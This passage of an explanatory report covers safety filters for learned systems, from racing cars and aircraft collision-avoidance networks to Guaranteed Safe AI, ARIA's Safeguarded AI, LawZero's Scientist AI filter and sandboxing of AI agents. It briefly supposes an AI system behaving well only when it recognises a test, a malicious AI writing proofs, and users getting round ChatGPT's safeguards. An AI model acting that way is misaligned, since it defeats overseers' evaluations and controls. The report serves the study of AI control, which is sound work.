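| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

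All three filters prevented every crash when their assumptions held. When grip was low, 10 laps with the permissive filter ended in a crash and 2 ran out of time, while the adjusted filter completed all 60 laps and was half a second faster than the strict one. A filter that completes 60 laps without a crash could still have a true crash rate of up to about 5 percent.

The adjusted filter's success with low grip was partly luck. The autoencoder's input contained no information about grip. Its confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and these happened to be the places where low grip mattered most. On a familiar bend that had iced over, confidence would probably stay high and the filter would relax when it should not. Borquez and Fisac state that their method requires confidence to be low where the filter's model is wrong.

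Relaxing the filter also recovered only a small part of the time lost to filtering. Laps with the adjusted filter were 1.2 seconds faster than laps with the strict one, but 6.6 seconds slower than the 15 laps that the unfiltered policy finished. The second comparison may be unfair, because those 15 laps could have come mainly from the easiest track.

In this design, a learned component adjusts the filter, but every setting it can choose is safe under the filter's assumptions. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone applied the same principle in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, with an optimiser in place of the learned component. A simple written rule steers a drone so that it passes an intruder at a chosen distance, and a policy computed by dynamic programming varies that distance during the encounter. If a regulator trusts the rule for a whole range of distances,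 it has less reason to worry about how the optimiser chooses among them.

### What the filter cannot see

A filter also depends on perception. Waymo's validation layer checks paths against objects that the driving network itself reports, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the check may miss them too.

In Look's driving experiments, a textbook planner hit far fewer stationary cars than UniAD's planner did with the same detections, so a filter using those detections could probably have prevented many of those crashes. It would have prevented few of the crashes with cars that steered at the test car, because UniAD did not predict that they would turn.

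A second, independent sensor system can help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) shows that if two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Real failures are rarely independent. Fog, for example, affects both cameras and laser sensors.

The filter could instead assume the worst about everything it can't see. Suppose a child might step out from behind a parked car 5 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react before braking at 8 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if its speed is at most 5.8 metres per second, or 21 km/h, so it would have to stay within that limit along a street lined with parked cars. Designers who want a higher speed have to assume that most parked cars don't hide a child, and then the filter no longer guarantees safety. Guan and colleagues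 list safety assurance while the car is driving among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance networks

A filter for the VerticalCAS networks can do better, because those networks copy a table that contains the correct advice for every grid point. Engineers can find every point where a network differs from the table and store the correct advice for it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such a system for VerticalCAS and for the related HorizontalCAS, which advises turns.

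Nine networks were trained for the vertical system and 40 for the horizontal one, and each network's advice was compared with the table's at every grid point. Wherever a network was wrong, the table's advice went on a list of exceptions, called the safety net. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---:|---:|
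| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network alone is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, which addresses the problem of certifying a network that sometimes disagrees with its table. Even a poor network can be made to match the table exactly, because the network's quality affects only the length of the list.

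The guarantee applies only at the grid points. Between them, the system uses the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate the scores. In the earlier example, the table's advice halfway between "climb" and "descend" was to level off. A safety net would issue "climb" or "descend" there instead.

The saving in memory is also doubtful. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a 4 GiB table, but that table holds a score for every advisory, while their networks learned only which advisory is best. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, stored at one byte each, would take about 35 MiB for the vertical system and 2 MiB for the horizontal one, less in each case than the networks and exceptions combined. They estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could also be compressed.

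Without the scores, the system also can't average over uncertain sensor readings, add a penalty at run time or combine the advice for several intruders, all of which ACAS X depends on.

These are reduced research prototypes. The horizontal one assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xa standard would have about 130 million states for each network, compared with 4 million here, so a real safety net would be much larger. It would also reproduce any mistakes in the table, such as the kind of failure to warn of danger that Jeannin and colleagues found in a prototype.

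### Guaranteed Safe AI

No table of right answers exists for a general AI system, which may write software, advise a ministry or run a laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose to make such systems safe by checking them against an explicit model. They call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
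- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The strongest evidence is a proof that the system never violates the specification. Weaker evidence includes a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computing. The world model may be a set of models with different probabilities, and it may leave some probabilities unspecified. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of overstating the danger.

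Katz, Julian and colleagues did all of this on a small scale for VerticalCAS. Their world model was a pessimistic description of how pilots respond, their specification was to avoid a near mid-air collision, and their verifier proved an upper limit on the probability of one.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. For comparison, they report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

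### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to use advanced AI in areas such as power grids, with a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only with mathematical safety guarantees. A successful demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

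The programme has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs.

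The new director, Nora Ammann, gave another reason in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, of May 2026. Ammann wrote that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, developers had also made risky AI openly available, which the original plan had assumed they might not do. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round will run to completion. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects.

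The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main results are still to come. It no longer aims to show that a gatekeeper can control a powerful general AI system, so that question is likely to stay open for longer. The change of course is not evidence that the gatekeeper would have failed technically.

### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, took a different route by founding LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

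LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are but has no goals of its own. It could be used as a filter for other AI systems. According to Bengio in *Introducing LawZero*, the filter would reject an agent's proposed action if it estimated that the action was likely to cause harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. Most training text is presented to the system as a record of who claimed what. For example, the system takes it as a fact that "A wrote that the drug is safe", but has to estimate the probability that the drug is safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from simply imitating what people say.

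Scientist AI's training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a predictor says a bank will probably fail, and this leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If developers then rewarded the predictor for being right, training could favour predictions that make themselves come true. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so its effect on the bank could not influence that round of training.

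When used as a filter, the predictor compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. In an invented example, the probability of harm is 0.1 percent without the action and 0.3 percent with it, so the action roughly triples the odds. If the designers allow at most a doubling, the system blocks the action.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

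P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly generated predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to understate the danger in many answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 false reassurances, and each occurred independently with probability ½, the chance of all 30 would be about one in a billion. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

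Nobody has measured either number. The errors of a neural network are also seldom independent. A predictor that had learned to treat any action described in technical language as harmless might give all 30 false reassurances because of that one mistake. The theorem would still hold, but R or C could be too large for the limit to be useful.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, attempts to trick the system with crafted inputs, or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The argument measures danger against the best estimate that the data allow, so it offers no protection from dangers the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for converting text into claims and facts, but no finished method.

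LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a working filter, but the list may have been incomplete.

Scientist AI also differs from the other filters in this section because its world model would be a trained network. People could read the statements it gives to support an estimate, but not most of what produced the estimate. One learned system would be checking another, and the safety of the pair would depend on whether training had produced an honest predictor.

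### Is a proof about a model worth having?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object most strongly to the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs need complete rules, and that no set close to complete exists for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, collecting data about the world accurate enough to apply them would be very hard.

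Dickson compares the approach with the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges. Theory made bridges safer because steel behaves much the same in every bridge, and a bridge does not change how traffic, wind and rivers behave. But an AI system that advises millions of people changes what those people do, and they may then use it in ways its designers did not model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations.

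Another objection is that some specifications, such as "do not manipulate the user", are much harder to write as formulas than "no two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically". A doctor who frightens a patient into giving up smoking may use similar words to a fraudster who frightens a pensioner into sending money. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally. They suggest using several specifications together, or a range of them with different probabilities, but this helps only if at least one of them captures the harm in question.

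In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proof itself adds little because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort listing what could go wrong and dealing with it directly.

Defenders have three main replies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a supporter, treats Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as the approach's most substantial critics.

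One reply is to start with narrow areas, as ARIA now does. Software is the most promising area, because the rules of a programming language are written down and programs follow them. Ammann cites a US military research programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. This is good evidence that proofs can protect real machines, but it concerns software components and provides little evidence about an AI system whose effects depend on how people respond to it.

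The next reply is that a guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of a disaster is below one in a million if the world model is right, and experts think there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall limit is then:

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1 percent

This figure is honest, but almost all of it comes from doubt about the model, so making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it. The reply therefore answers the charge of false certainty, but it also confirms Hatfield-Dodds's point that the difficulty lies in the model.

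Pessimistic assumptions can sometimes make up for a lack of detail. Katz, Julian and colleagues did not need to know how pilots think, because an aircraft can climb or descend only so fast whatever its pilot does. No similar physical limit applies to the effect of a persuasive message or new software on a society.

### What AI provers change

The third reply is that AI will do much of the work. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts most of Dickson's specific points, but argues that AI systems are likely to become much more mathematically sophisticated within a decade, so the slow adoption of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to their future.

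Later work on proofs has supported this reply. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, an AI system that solves problems from mathematical olympiads and writes its proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Proving software correct has historically become much harder as the software grew, but Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

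If a reliable checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true even if a malicious AI wrote the proof, so an AI prover can be useful without being trustworthy. Dalrymple also expects proof checking to be harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a program can pass a list of tests by handling only those cases, while a proof has to cover every case.

The verifier is therefore becoming much less of an obstacle. The world model has not benefited in the same way, because no program can check whether it is true. Even if Lean confirmed every step of a proof about ACAS X, people would have to measure pilots to find out that they take eight seconds to respond instead of five. AI can help collect and analyse such measurements, propose variables that people forgot and search for cases in which a model fails. But if an AI system writes the model, people still have to check that the model doesn't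 leave out a danger.

Ammann similarly concludes in the ARIA thesis that, as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for examining them. The thesis also proposes checking during operation whether new observations still fit the world model. This would have helped the racing cars in Borquez and Fisac's test, because a filter that detected a car braking less than predicted could have corrected its estimate of the grip.

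One aim of ARIA's cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents, which is probably where an explicit filter can help with general AI soonest. An agent has to send a request to the operating system whenever it opens a file or connects to a network. Engineers can specify exactly which requests to allow, and may be able to prove that the agent can't get around the check. If the hardware works as the model assumes, such a proof could show that the agent never reads files outside its own folder, but not that a report it writes there is true.
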